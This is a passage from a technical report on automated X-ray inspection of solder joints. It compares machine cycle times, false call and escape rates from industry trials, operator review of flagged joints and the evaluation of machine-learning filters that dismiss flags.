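These figures allow a rough estimate of the other terms in the formula. If the standard field times apply to the automotive board, each field took 4.5 seconds less, so a saving of 35 seconds means about eight fields. Eight fields take 62 seconds at 7.7 seconds each and 26 seconds at 3.2, which leaves about 9 seconds for everything else in both cases. Those 9 seconds explain why a 2.4-fold gain per field gave only a twofold gain per board, and they limit what faster imaging could achieve. ViTrox advertises 1.85 seconds for a full field of view on its own machines, and at that rate the automotive board would take only another 11 seconds less.

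The cycle time of 35 seconds left little margin, since the machine could inspect 103 boards an hour and the takt time of 37 seconds required 97. If it had run for only 85% of the time, as Zhao and colleagues assumed for theirs, it would have inspected 87 an hour. The real shortfall would be smaller because the rest of the line also stops now and then. Shichiro does not specify whether the 35 seconds include loading. If they do not, 4 seconds of handling would push the cycle past 37 seconds unless the machine loaded one board while imaging another.

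### Published times

Few makers publish an inspection time together with the size of the board, and fewer also give the number of joints. Omron's *VT-X750 In-line Full Inspection System* lists a time of around 20 seconds for the current generation to inspect both sides of a 160 × 240 mm board, not counting loading and unloading. The board has two BGAs, two similar packages with flat contacts instead of balls, four chips with visible leads, two connectors and 1,500 small parts. Omron had published this time by April 2022.

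GÖPEL has given two times for the same board dimensions, 216 × 164 mm. An assembly with more than 8,000 joints took about 40 seconds, according to SMT007 Magazine's *GOEPEL electronics’ Faster X-ray Inspection with X-Line 3D* (2015). A panel of four boards with several BGAs took 26 seconds on average, according to SMT007 Magazine (2018). Between those reports, GÖPEL sped up board transfer and raised the top scanning speed to 510 mm per second, according to SMT007 Magazine's *Goepel Inline X-ray System Offers Shorter Cycle Times and Faster PCB Handling* (2017).

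The 2018 wording leaves some doubt about whether 216 × 164 mm is the size of the panel or of each board in it. The panel is much more likely, because if each board were that large, the machine would have covered 54 cm² per second, which is faster than GÖPEL's headline speed.

A customer's comparison is more useful because it used the same board on three machines. *MiTAC Becomes First V810 XXL & V810 S2EX AXI User of ViTrox* (SMT007 Magazine, 2015) reports that MiTAC Computer, a contract manufacturer in China, tested a two-processor server motherboard with 3,653 parts. The old 5DX took 330 seconds to check the key parts alone. Two ViTrox machines checked all the parts, one in 182 seconds and the newer one in 90, which is 3.7 times as fast as the 5DX. MiTAC had some reason to present the ViTrox machines well, because it had bought both and was announcing the purchase.

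| Machine and date | Board | Coverage | Seconds per board | Loading | cm² per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agilent 5DX, 2007 | Five network boards, sizes not given | 94–99% of joints | 184–410 | Not stated | – | Zhao and colleagues |
| Agilent 5DX, 2015 | Server board, 449 × 162 mm | Key parts | 330 | Not stated | 2.2 | SMT007 Magazine |
| ViTrox V810 XXL, 2015 | Same server board | Full | 182 | Not stated | 4.0 | SMT007 Magazine |
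| ViTrox V810 S2EX, 2015 | Same server board | Full | 90 | Not stated | 8.1 | SMT007 Magazine |
| GÖPEL X Line 3D, 2015 | 216 × 164 mm, over 8,000 joints | Full | About 40 | Not stated | 8.9 | SMT007 Magazine |
| GÖPEL X Line 3D, 2018 | Panel of four, 216 × 164 mm | Full | 26 on average | Not stated | 13.6 | SMT007 Magazine |
| Omron VT-X750, 2017 | Automotive board, size not given | Not stated | About 35 | Not stated | – | Shichiro |
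| Omron VT-X750, 2022 | 160 × 240 mm, about 1,500 parts | Full | About 20 | Excluded | 19.2 | Omron |

Each rate is the area of the board, counted once, divided by the time. The rates are a rough guide for comparing boards of different sizes, and the highest and lowest come from very different boards and settings.

Optical inspection is faster, but on a small board the best X-ray machines are no longer far behind. Omron gives a top speed of 67 cm² per second for its cameras at 12.5 µm, about three and a half times its X-ray rate. At that speed, one side of the 160 × 240 mm board takes just under 6 seconds. A camera images only one side at a time, while the X-ray machine checks both in one pass. Inspecting both sides optically would therefore take about 11 seconds plus a second loading, compared with 20 seconds by X-ray.

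Recent announcements advertise faster imaging but rarely give a time for a whole board. GÖPEL's figure of less than 2 seconds, from September 2026, and ViTrox's 1.85 seconds are both for a single field. TRI advertises up to 20% higher performance than its previous model, according to Electronics For You's *High-Speed 3D X-Ray Inspection System*. Saki, a Japanese maker, advertised a 50% cut in cycle time in SMT007 Magazine's *Saki Adds Ultra-High-Speed 3D AXI Solution* (2023). These percentages are useful mainly to a factory that knows how long the older machine takes on its own boards.

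The 20-second figure for Omron's VT-X750 still applies to a current product. Bergmeier (2025, *Omron high-speed AXI and precise 3D CT imaging*) saw the third, faster version of the machine at the Productronica trade fair that November.

### Why many boards take longer

Makers choose the boards and settings for their published times, so it is safest to treat these as best cases. Headline speeds are even less representative of factory conditions. GÖPEL's machine covers 40 cm² per second in full 3D, according to Evertiq's *GOEPEL introduces new X-Ray Inspection System*. At that speed a 216 × 164 mm board would take 9 seconds, but GÖPEL's examples took 26 and 40 seconds. The headline speed probably covers only the scanning.

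Omron's 20 seconds probably depend on a coarse pixel size. The company describes the current version as three times as fast as the VT-X700, which suggests about 2.6 seconds per field. At that rate the machine could image about eight fields in 20 seconds, and each would have to be roughly 7 cm square to cover the board. On a detector with 6.7 million pixels, like GÖPEL's, each pixel would cover about 27 µm, close to the VT-X750's coarsest setting of 30 µm. With 10 µm pixels, the same board would need nearly 60 fields and about two and a half minutes. These figures are only estimates, since Omron's detector may be larger and the program may skip empty areas, but a buyer who needs to see small voids should not plan on 20 seconds.

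Inspecting fewer joints also shortens inspection considerably. Zhao and colleagues stopped X-raying parts that had shown no defects for six months and left those to the cameras. They kept X-raying every BGA, other hidden joints, chips with closely spaced leads and parts critical to the board's function. The share of joints X-rayed fell from 94–99% to 50–56%, and inspection times fell from 184–410 seconds to 80–206 seconds.

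The savings varied widely between boards, despite similar new coverage. Two boards still took half as long as before, while another fell from 305 seconds to 80. The position of the remaining joints may explain this. Skipping a capacitor next to a BGA saves no imaging because the machine has to image that area anyway, but skipping the only parts in a corner of the board saves a whole field of view. The number of joints is therefore a poor guide to cycle time. Zhao and colleagues recommended full coverage for new products, especially those with new package types, so a factory may need the longer cycle time when it starts production.

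GÖPEL's software also lets the programmer choose the number of views per field to match the acquisition time to the available cycle time. Single-sided boards need fewer views and are inspected much faster, according to ELE Times. Double-sided boards need more views to separate their layers. If the cycle time is too short for that, the programmer can take fewer views and accept poorer images.

In *Can AXI Meet Zero Defect Quality Standards?*, Neubrand, a product manager at General Electric's X-ray business, objected to this practice. Neubrand wrote that line speed normally determines how deeply an inline machine inspects, and argued that the need to keep escapes and false calls low should determine the inspection time instead. This argument suited General Electric's products, because the company sold high-precision machines for use away from the line, where takt time matters less. It is still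 a good reason to ask for the number of views and the pixel size whenever a maker quotes a time.

Heavily shaded joints need longer exposures or extra processing. If a heat sink or thick copper layer lets through only a quarter of the beam, the detector needs four times the exposure to collect as many X-rays. Collecting fewer makes the image noisier. ViTrox offers a separate imaging and reconstruction method for heavily shaded parts, including some BGAs and high-speed connectors, but it advertises a time of 1.85 seconds per field without giving a figure for that method. AI accelerator boards often have thick copper and large heat sinks, so inspection times for small automotive or network boards are a poor guide to theirs.

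With the same beam, doubling the exposure time also doubles the X-ray dose, which can damage memory chips. Shichiro credits faster scanning and an aluminium filter with cutting the dose per board to 23% of the VT-X700's. ViTrox reports doses of 15 milligray or less at some customers' sites, against a strict limit of 30.

A factory that needs a reliable cycle time figure has to run its own board through the machine. Omron's software can simulate the time for each part in advance, and Bergmeier reports that customers can test real samples on the company's machines at a centre in Stuttgart.

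## False calls and escapes

An inspection machine can flag a good solder joint as defective, which is a false call, or pass a defective joint, which is an escape. Taking fewer or coarser images saves time but tends to cause more of both errors, because good and bad joints then look more alike.

Mendez and colleagues measure the two errors like this:

false call rate = good joints flagged / all good joints inspected

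escape rate = defective joints passed / all defective joints inspected

Good joints vastly outnumber bad ones, so even a low false call rate can produce many false calls. Suppose a board has 20,000 joints and 10 of them are defective. A false call rate of 500 parts per million (ppm), or 0.05%, produces about 10 false calls, whereas an escape rate of 10% produces one escape.

Published rates are not always calculated the same way. Engineers at Flextronics, who ran several of the trials below, divide false calls by all joints rather than by good joints alone. The difference is negligible on an ordinary board, but in a test package where one ball in eight is defective, it makes the rate an eighth lower. Escape rates depend on which defects a study counts. Mendez and colleagues generally leave out faults that X-rays cannot show, such as a dead chip. A study that includes such faults will report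 more escapes from the same machine.

The share of sound boards with at least one false call is far higher than the false-call rate per joint, because a board can have thousands of joints and a single flag is enough to delay the board.

### One limit, two errors

When the measurements of good and bad joints overlap, moving the limit to reduce false calls increases escapes, and vice versa. In 2013, Castellanos, Gutierrez and colleagues measured this trade-off on two production boards from different factories, each with a 1,017-ball BGA (*Head in Pillow X-ray Inspection at Flextronics*).

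The engineers first examined the balls with a manual X-ray machine, tilting its detector by 55 to 68° and turning it around each joint. They found 45 defective balls on board 495 and two on board 266. One of the 47 defects was a crack, and the rest were head-in-pillow joints. They then ran both boards through four types of AXI machine at several sites.

Machine 1, a laminography system, gave each ball an outlier score at two layers, reflecting how unusual the ball looked there. The program flagged a ball if its score was too low at the pad or too high at the middle of the ball. At one site, the engineers tightened both limits step by step on board 495:

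| Limits (pad / middle) | Defects missed, of 45 | Escape rate | False calls | False calls, ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 / 6 | 45 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| −5 / 5 | 45 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| −4 / 4 | 41 | 91% | 1 | 983 |
| −3.5 / 3.5 | 39 | 87% | 2 | 1,967 |
| −3 / 3 | 27 | 60% | 7 | 6,883 |
| −2.5 / 2.5 | 18 | 40% | 15 | 14,749 |

Castellanos and colleagues usually advise against programs with more than 3,000 ppm of false calls, especially for boards made in large numbers. That limit allows three false calls on this BGA. The tightest setting in the table that stays within the limit misses 39 of the 45 defects.

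The scores of individual balls show why the trade-off is so poor. With the limits at −3 and 3, the middle layer caught 15 defects with no false calls. The pad layer caught only three more defects and caused all seven false calls. The three lowest pad scores, −4.06, −3.77 and −3.37, all belonged to good joints. The lowest score from a defective joint was −3.29, so any pad limit that caught a defect would also flag at least three good joints.

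Programmers can sometimes reduce one type of error without increasing the other. On these boards, the pads under the outer balls were about 0.53 mm wide and those under the inner balls about 0.48 mm. When the engineers gave the two groups separate limits, machine 1 missed 15 defects on board 495 instead of 27, with the same seven false calls.

### Four machines, the same two boards

Across all the machines and sites, escapes ranged from 2% to 98% and false calls from 0 to about 6,400 ppm. The rates below combine both boards, which together had 47 defects among 2,034 balls.

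| Machine | Site | Defects missed | Escape rate | False calls | False calls, ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (laminography) | 1 | 46 | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 28 | 60% | 12 | 5,900 |
| 1 | 3 | 24 | 51% | 13 | 6,391 |
| 2 (tomosynthesis) | 1 | 16 | 34% | 3 | 1,475 |
| 3 (tomosynthesis) | 1 | 13 | 28% | 9 | 4,425 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 15% | 12 | 5,900 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 11% | 7 | 3,441 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 17% | 12 | 5,900 |
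| 4 (tomosynthesis) | 2 | 2 | 4% | 4 | 1,967 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4% | 1 | 492 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4 | 1,967 |

The low false call rate in the first row is misleading on its own. Machine 1 at site 1, running with its default settings, caught one of 47 defects, so its results were almost the same as if it had flagged nothing.

The tomosynthesis machines did better than the laminography machine, which is consistent with laminography smearing the balls into the pad layer. But no machine was best at everything. The tomosynthesis machines had difficulty with one shape of head-in-pillow that machine 1 could detect, and machine 1 had difficulty with another. Castellanos and colleagues did not publish inspection times, so machine 4 may have needed extra seconds to achieve its accuracy.

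Every machine missed the crack, which was 9 µm wide. Machine 4's only escape at site 4 must therefore have been the crack, so it caught all 46 head-in-pillow joints there. The crack had barely changed the shape of the solder. Machine 1 gave it a pad score of 0.04 at site 3, and machine 4 measured more solder at the pad of the cracked joint than at any other defective joint. A limit that caught the crack would also have flagged a large part of the package.

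A factory should expect worse results than machine 4's, because the engineers adjusted the limits on the same boards they used for the test. In production, someone has to choose the limit before knowing which balls are bad. At site 2, machine 4 flagged any ball with less than 0.129 mm² of solder at the pad on board 266, but the limit on board 495 was 0.144 mm². The engineers set separate limits because the two factories' joints differed slightly in shape and volume. Using 0.144 mm² on both boards would have flagged at least 19 good joints on board 266, and using 0.129 mm² on both would have missed at least six more defects on board 495.

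Flextronics also tested its recommended settings on boards that customers had returned, which is closer to normal use. Machines 1 and 3 each missed three of eight defects, and machine 4 missed one. Eight defects are too few to give a reliable escape rate, but the results are a reason not to assume it will be as low as 2%.

The same machine can also give different results from one run to the next. The engineers ran both boards through machine 1 nine times with unchanged settings. False calls on the two boards ranged from 16 to 23, and escapes from 27 to 29. The machine caught both defects on board 266 in only two of the nine runs. So a programmer who changes a limit and sees three fewer false calls on the next run cannot tell whether the change helped.

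Castellanos and colleagues traced this to the measurements. For most of the scores used to find head-in-pillow joints, around 30% of the variation came from the measuring process rather than from the joints, a level they considered borderline. Measurements of ball diameter were more repeatable but are less useful for finding this defect.

### Stacked packages and memory sockets

False call rates are even higher for stacked packages, in which one BGA sits on top of another. In *Characterization of Solder Defects in Package on Packages with AXI Systems*, Feng, Geiger and colleagues tested the top layer of a three-layer stack. That layer had 216 balls, each 0.25 mm across, and manual X-ray inspection had identified 27 of them as defective.

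One tomosynthesis machine missed one of the defects and made 6 false calls, and another missed two and made 10. A planar CT machine missed one and made 4. Divided by 216 balls, the false call rates are 27,778, 46,296 and 18,518 ppm, respectively. One team member worked for Saki, which makes planar CT machines, and the machines' results differed by only a few joints.

The planar CT machine compared the volume of solder in the lower and upper parts of each ball and flagged ratios of 1.25 or more. The team also tried other limits:

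| Volume ratio limit | Defects missed, of 27 | False calls | False calls, ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 8 | 1 | 4,630 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 4 | 18,519 |
| 1.20 | 1 | 10 | 46,296 |
| 1.16 | 0 | 25 | 115,741 |

Catching the last defect raised false calls from 4 to 25. That defect's ratio was about 1.16, close to the layer's average of 1.13.

A board can have a much lower false call rate than the 18,518 ppm of one package on it. Suppose the package has 1% of the board's 20,000 joints, and the other joints have a false call rate of 300 ppm. The package produces about four false calls and the other joints produce about six. The package therefore accounts for 40% of the false calls, but the rate for the whole board is about 500 ppm.

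Most joints on a board are easier to judge than the balls in this stack, which are small and have other layers of solder above and below them. The engineers also set tight limits because they knew that the package contained defects. The rates are coarse because there were so few balls. A single false call among 216 balls is a rate of 4,630 ppm.

Careful programming can greatly improve the results for a difficult part. Ooi, Khaw and colleagues, in *AXI Applications with BTC and Connectors in Flextronics*, worked on a 20-layer board with 24 memory sockets of 240 pins each. With one limit on solder thickness, a machine missed 6 of 21 defects and made 3 false calls. With a tighter limit, it missed none but made 28 false calls. After further tuning, two different machines missed none of the 21, with false call rates below 1,500 ppm. A machine that misses 13% of such defects would still catch all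 21 about one time in twenty, so this result does not prove that either machine would catch every one.

### Error rates for whole boards

The largest study of whole boards, Oresjo's *Results from 2007 Industry Defect Level and Test Effectiveness Studies*, collected 2007 inspection records from 14 companies that used the 5DX laminography machine. The records covered 726,091 boards and 3.7 billion joints.

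Operators at these companies marked 327 joints per million for repair, a measure called defects per million opportunities (DPMO). The rate ranged from under 50 at some companies to over 2,000 at one. The true defect rate was higher, because cameras and human inspectors had already caught some defects before the X-ray stage and the X-ray machines missed others.

About 61% of the defects were insufficient solder, misaligned parts or raised parts, which Oresjo considered very likely to pass electrical tests. On ten randomly chosen board types, roughly three quarters of the defects were isolated rather than recurring in the same place, and sampling usually misses isolated defects.

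Oresjo also combined the results of nine factory trials. Each trial put the same boards through X-ray inspection, in-circuit test and a third method (camera inspection, human inspection or functional test). Nobody repaired the boards between tests, except to fix shorts found by in-circuit test. Together, the three methods found 865 defects on 421 boards. X-ray inspection found 779 of them, or 90%, compared with 26% for in-circuit test and 24% for the third method.

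Agilent, which made the 5DX X-ray system, commissioned the study and had carried out the trials. It also sold in-circuit testers, so it had an interest in more than one of the products compared.

A more serious problem is that the 865 defects include only those that at least one test found. A defect that only X-ray inspection could show was therefore counted only if X-ray inspection caught it. This applies to many of the defects, since X-ray alone found 536 of the 779.

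The other tests provide a partial check on the 90% figure. Together they found 329 defects, of which X-ray inspection caught 243, or 74%. That figure is probably too low for solder joints, because electrical tests also find faults inside components, which X-rays cannot show. The 90% is probably too high, because it leaves out the defects that every test missed.

In a 2011 trial, reprinted by Circuits Assembly, Flextronics reported escape rates of 7.25% for in-circuit test, 8.7% for one X-ray machine and under 5% for another. The in-circuit rate differs from Oresjo's because Flextronics appears to have counted only the defects that each machine was set up to test, whereas Oresjo counted all known defects. In-circuit test found just 48% of all the defects on one of the Flextronics boards. The X-ray escape rates were much lower than those for head-in-pillow because the trial involved more ordinary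 defects, such as shorts and insufficient solder.

Factories have more trouble measuring their escape rates. Mendez and colleagues explain that factories have to rely on later tests, which miss many of the same defects. Some faults also arise after the X-ray stage, when staff handle the board or add parts. The paper treats an escape rate below 5% as best practice and 10% or more as typical of a beginner, but a factory with weak later tests could report a low rate when its true rate is higher.

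### How many flags are real

The share of flags that are real depends on both the machine and how common defects are. On a board with 20,000 joints, Oresjo's average of 327 DPMO means about 6.5 real flags. A false call rate of 500 ppm adds 10 false ones, so about 40% of the flags are real.

With the same machine, a factory at 50 DPMO would get one real flag for every 10 false ones, and a factory at 2,000 DPMO would get 40. Better soldering therefore makes each flag less likely to be real. An undated I-Connect007 article gives a defect level of 235 per million joints, at which about a third of the flags would be real.

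In an extreme case, Feng and colleagues found no more defective joints in Flextronics's stacked package at their site after the company improved its soldering process in late 2013. Any later flags on that package were false calls, however well the machine was working.

The 500 ppm in this example is a demanding target. Mendez and colleagues regard a rate below 500 ppm as best practice for boards made in large numbers, 1,500 to 2,000 ppm as good practice, and more than 4,000 ppm as entry level. Programmers cut the rate on one board with 20,744 joints from 1,800 to 600 ppm by regularly correcting the limits that caused the most false calls. That still left about 12 false calls per board. The average across all boards at one factory fell from nearly 6,000 to 2,500 ppm in six months.

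Even an excellent rate per joint means that nearly every large board gets a false call. If each good joint has the same probability p of a false call, independently of the others, the chance that a sound board with N joints gets at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 20,000 joints and a rate of 500 ppm, the chance is 99.995%. At 100 ppm it is still 86%. To keep it to 5%, the rate has to satisfy

p = 1 − 0.95^(1/20,000) ≈ 0.0000026

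or about 2.6 ppm. That is almost 200 times lower than 500 ppm. A board with 5,000 joints would need about 10 ppm.

Real false calls are not independent, so the share of boards that pass without one can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. If the machine flags the same good joint on every board, no board passes cleanly, even though the average rate is only 50 ppm. If most false calls come from a few badly warped boards, the share that passes cleanly is higher than predicted.

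If the 6.5 real flags are 90% of the defects on a board, about 0.7 defects per board escape. By the same formula, roughly half of all boards would leave the X-ray machine with at least one undetected defect, although later tests would catch some of them.

### Newer evidence and standards

Most published trials of X-ray machines on known defects are more than ten years old. Detectors and reconstruction have improved since then, so the false-call and escape rates for particular machines are out of date. These rates still depend on limits and defect levels, because of how the inspection programs make decisions.

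More recent data on false calls comes mainly from optical inspection. In *Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production*, Pfab, Eichler and colleagues (2024) published 132 days of records from boards that an optical machine flagged. They report that a large majority of such flags are false. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) describes machine-learning filters that some factories are trying, which recheck flagged boards before an operator sees them.

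Reducing false calls remains a selling point for X-ray equipment too. Datest (2026) advertised a talk by Viscom's chief executive on reducing them through better programming and AI-assisted image processing, but gave no error rates.

Industry standards have only recently begun to cover false calls and escapes for X-ray machines. In December 2024 IPC, which publishes standards for electronics manufacturing, issued IPC-9716, *Requirements for Automated Optical Inspection (AOI) Process Control for Printed Board Assemblies*, which applied only to optical inspection. It defines both terms, sets requirements for calibration, repeatability and limits, and includes a table of escape rates for three classes of product, from general electronics to life support.

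The IPC-9716A revision extended the standard to X-ray and solder paste inspection in the second quarter of 2026, according to I-Connect007 (2026). The revision builds on IPC's *Generic Requirements for Automated Inspection Process Control* (2026), which covers detectability, limits and the analysis of measurement systems. That analysis includes repeat tests like those in which Flextronics found its head-in-pillow scores borderline.

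## Reviewing flagged joints

The operator who reviews a flagged joint either passes it or sends the board for repair. The operator may mistakenly pass a real defect that the machine caught, or order an unnecessary repair that could damage a good board. Some factories now use a machine-learning filter to dismiss many of the flags before an operator reviews them, which saves labour but can also let real defects through.

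### At the review station

A review station is a computer with review software, usually beside the conveyor just after the inspection machine. *Verification of Inspection Results* (Kokott, 2017) describes software from GÖPEL, Kokott's employer, that shows a flagged spot next to an image of a good board. It can also show angled views and results from the solder paste and optical inspections. A skilled operator can then usually judge the flag without seeing the board. One person at a central station can therefore review flags from several lines, which saves labour because a single line may not keep an operator busy.

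Mendez and colleagues reproduce the review record of a board with 7,777 inspected pins. The machine flagged 12 pins, and the operator dismissed 11 as false calls. The machine had reported a short at the twelfth, but the operator found too little solder. The pin was defective, but without the review the repair technician would have had the wrong diagnosis.

The operator also needs a rule for what counts as a defect. I-Connect007's *Knocking Down the Bone Pile* summarises industry standards under which a BGA ball passes if voids take up no more than 30% of its area in the X-ray image. The limit may be only 10% for aerospace, defence and medical products.

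If the first images leave doubt, the operator can order another from an oblique angle, often on a separate machine, to check for defects such as head-in-pillow. According to I-Connect007, opens and voids are sometimes hard to make out even on good equipment, and technicians need training to read the images. An endoscope, a thin camera aimed under the package, can show the solder surface in some of the inner rows.

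Flextronics usually took a second image of flagged joints in its stacked packages, using a 2D machine, and repaired only the real defects. It did this because good and bad joints looked much alike in the automated machines' images but obviously different in the 2D images, as *Characterization of Solder Defects in Package-on-Package with AXI Systems for Inspection Quality* (Feng, Geiger and colleagues, 2015) reports. The company's trials also used 2D images as their reference, so they could not measure how often those images were wrong.

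### What a wrong repair does

Repairing a BGA means replacing the whole package, so a false call on one ball can destroy hundreds of good joints. *Rework Process Window and Microstructural Analysis for Lead-Free Mirrored Bga Design Points*, by Kelly, Ferrill and colleagues, describes how the technician bakes the board, takes off the heat sink, melts the solder with hot gas, lifts the package off, cleans the pads and solders on a new package.

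The heat also reaches other joints. Lead-free solder melts at about 217°C. In three trial heating profiles, the joints under repair peaked at 233 to 238°C. A second BGA directly beneath them on the other side of the board reached 232, 231 and 213°C, so its solder melted again in two of the three trials. Joints that melt only partly can harden with voids or an irregular shape. Kelly and colleagues therefore recommend melting the second package's joints completely if the technician cannot keep them cool. The problem is worst on thin boards, about 1.2 to 1.6 mm thick.

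A repair can also leave a fault that causes a failure only later, in use. On one set of test boards, flux from the repair ran through holes in the board and pooled under the package on the far side, where it did not get hot enough to become harmless. Metal filaments grew in the flux and made the package fail. Such a board would probably pass its electrical tests straight after the repair.

SMT007 Magazine adds that heat can warp the board, lift its pads, or damage nearby capacitors, crystals and plastic parts. According to Mendez and colleagues, repaired joints are often the first to fail.

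### Why operators miss real defects

Mendez and colleagues argue that an operator who reviews ten or more false calls for every real defect soon assumes that most flags are false. They support this with a trial in which 95 operators each reviewed 6,000 images from 28 boards, including 1,423 real defects. Four in five operators passed one or more real defects on at least half the boards.

That result could reflect a low miss rate, because the boards had about 51 real defects each. An operator who missed only 1.4% of them would still pass at least one on about half the boards. Real defects made up 24% of the images, far more than one in eleven. Mendez and colleagues report no comparison group with fewer false calls, so the trial shows that operators make mistakes in a long review but does not isolate the effect of false calls.

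Psychologists have better evidence that people miss rare targets more often. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and airport security staff show the effect despite their training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts targets at well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks.

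Real defects are usually more common than that at a review station. They made up about 40% of flags in the earlier example of a 20,000-joint board with 500 ppm of false calls. But the share can be much lower. In factory records analysed by Cristaldi, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) in *Optimizing Defect Detection*, operators confirmed defects in 920 of the 30,401 components flagged by an optical machine, or 3%. The search experiments are only a rough guide to this work, because review software shows the operator where to look.

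### How a filter works

A filter's model learns from past flags and the operators' verdicts on them. The filter then handles each new flag in four steps:

1. The inspection machine flags a joint and sends its images or measurements to the filter.
2. The software puts them into a standard form, for example by cropping the images around the joint.
3. The model gives the joint a score for how likely it is to be defective.
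4. If the score is below a threshold, the filter releases the joint as good. Otherwise the joint goes to the operator.

*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, a 2025 case study from Siemens, measures such filters by the review work they save and the real defects they release. Applied to joints, its definitions are:

volume reduction = good joints released / all good joints flagged

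slip rate = defective joints released / all defective joints flagged

The filter checks only the joints that the inspection machine flagged, so it cannot catch defects the machine missed. Each defective joint that the filter wrongly clears adds to those missed defects, unless the operator would have passed it anyway.

### An X-ray filter from 2020

*Deep Learning Based Defect Detection for Solder Joints on Industrial X-Ray Circuit* (2020) was an early attempt to filter the joints that X-ray inspection flags. The journal version, *Deep learning based solder joint defect detection on industrial printed circuit board* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), compares four neural networks. Keysight Technologies, an electronics test company, employed two of the researchers and helped fund the work.

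The data came from 518,292 through-hole joints, in which a component's pin passes through the board. A 3D X-ray machine had flagged all of them, but specialists judged only about 15% to be defective.

Most joints had images of four layers, but some had only one and others had six. The team added blank layers until every joint had six. Three of the networks received the six layers stacked as they were. The fourth received the first layer combined with a map of how much each pixel varied between layers.

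The machine also supplied a box marking each joint, but some boxes were too small or off-centre. For the three networks with stacked layers, the software cut out a square with sides 1.5 times the length of the box's longer side. The fourth network received a wider view, which often included neighbouring joints, and the box as a separate input. In one example where the box cut off part of the joint, the image areas that influenced this network's decision still covered most of the joint.

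The team tested the networks on 206,800 good joints and 33,177 defective ones, all from board types absent from the training data. At a slip rate of 10%, the best network released 73.3% of the good joints (about 151,600) and 10% of the defective ones (about 3,300), so roughly one released joint in 47 was defective. At a slip rate of 5%, the best release rate for good joints was only 45.4%.

The table shows how the two results affect escapes on the earlier 20,000-joint board, which had 10 false calls, 6.5 real flags and about 0.7 escapes. It assumes that the operator judges every remaining flag correctly.

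| Filter | Flags reviewed per board | Escapes per board | Escape rate | Boards with at least one escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 0.7 | 10% | 51% |
| 45% volume reduction, 5% slip | 11.6 | 1.0 | 14.5% | 65% |
| 73% volume reduction, 10% slip | 8.5 | 1.4 | 19% | 75% |

The more aggressive filter halves the review work but nearly doubles the escapes. The true increase in escapes would be smaller, because operators would have missed some of those defects anyway. The filter also raises the share of real defects among the flags operators see from 39% to 69%, which may make operators less inclined to dismiss a flag.

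A factory could try using the saved labour to support tighter limits on the machine, which would catch more defects. On the stacked package that Feng and colleagues tested, catching the last of 27 defects raised false calls from 4 to 25. A filter with 73% volume reduction would cut those 25 to about 7. But at a slip rate of 10%, it would also release two or three of the 27 defects, while the tighter limit had caught only one more. The combination would catch more defects overall only if the slip rate were below about 4%.

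### Testing on tomorrow's boards

The Siemens case study examined how researchers evaluate such filters. It used optical inspection records, so its error rates do not apply to X-ray images, but most of its criticisms of those evaluations still apply.

The study's first objection is to judging models by accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. About 99% of the flags in its data were false, so a dummy model that released everything was 99.2% accurate. It beat all but one of the trained models in accuracy, yet it let every defect through. Many papers also set no target for success. The Siemens researchers set their targets beforehand: at least 40% volume reduction and at most 1% slip.

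Another mistake is to choose the threshold after seeing the test results. With the ideal threshold for the test data, one model could release 92% of the false calls within the slip limit. With a threshold fixed beforehand, it averaged 60% volume reduction and 1.5% slip, which exceeded the limit. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues set thresholds that gave a 10% slip rate on one group of boards, but the rate on the test boards was 12 to 14%.

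Researchers also often report only one training run, although results can vary widely with the random starting values alone. Few publish their data or code, so others cannot check the results. The study also criticises papers for not trying tools that build models automatically.

The most serious problem is that researchers seldom check whether the data changes over time. The Siemens researchers put their records in chronological order and built their models on the first half, holding back a random fifth of it for testing. Two models met both targets on that test, with average slip rates of 0.8% and 1.0%. The researchers then ran both models on the second half in five batches. Slip rates were 7% and 10% in the first batch and ranged from 5% to 15% overall. Volume reduction stayed near or above its target, so a factory that tracked only the labour saved would not have noticed the higher slip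 rates.

A random split hides such changes because it puts flags from the same period into both the training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues split by board type, which is a harder test of how a filter handles new products, but it does not show how the filter will perform after months of changes to the process.

A filter is hard to monitor in use because nobody looks at the joints it releases. The Siemens researchers suggest checking a random sample of them. Suppose 10,000 flags include 100 real defects, and the filter releases about 8,000 joints. If the slip rate has risen to 10%, ten of the released joints are defective, and a 5% sample of 400 joints has only a 40% chance of including one or more of them. A smaller sample would be enough for X-ray flags with a higher share of real defects.

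### Recent results and makers' claims

Factory results for X-ray filters from 2025 and 2026 are scarce, and most recent work concerns related problems. Cristaldi and colleagues used mainly optical data and report that their models raised the share of real defects among flags from 3% to over 80%. However, they had balanced the data by pairing defective components with similar good ones. If the test set was balanced too, the better model's results imply a share of only about 20% on the factory's actual flags. That model would also have passed about 11% of the real defects as good.

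*3D CT Slice Image-Based Algorithm for Non-Wet Defect Inspection in Solder Joints* (2025) describes software that classifies each layer in X-ray images of semiconductor packages and rejects a joint if enough layers look defective. It found every defect without a false call "under optimal settings", but here too it is unclear when those settings were chosen. *An industrial X-ray inspection framework for SMT solder bridge detection in BGA* reports high recall on production images, using few labelled examples, but covers only bridges. Both methods detect defects directly rather than filtering another machine's flags.

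*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reviews work on second-stage filters and warns that aggressive filtering may suppress genuine defects. In one semiconductor system it describes, the last stage correctly accepted 99.44% of good units, but 1.8% of the units it accepted were defective.

Equipment makers advertise better figures. ViTrox claims up to 95% accuracy and up to 80% coverage for the AI review on its X-ray machines, with false calls below 15% and escapes below 0.1%. The meaning of the escape figure depends heavily on what it is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of all flags, and 15% of flags are real, the filter releases up to 0.7% of the real defects. That would still be far better than the slip rates Zhang and colleagues report.

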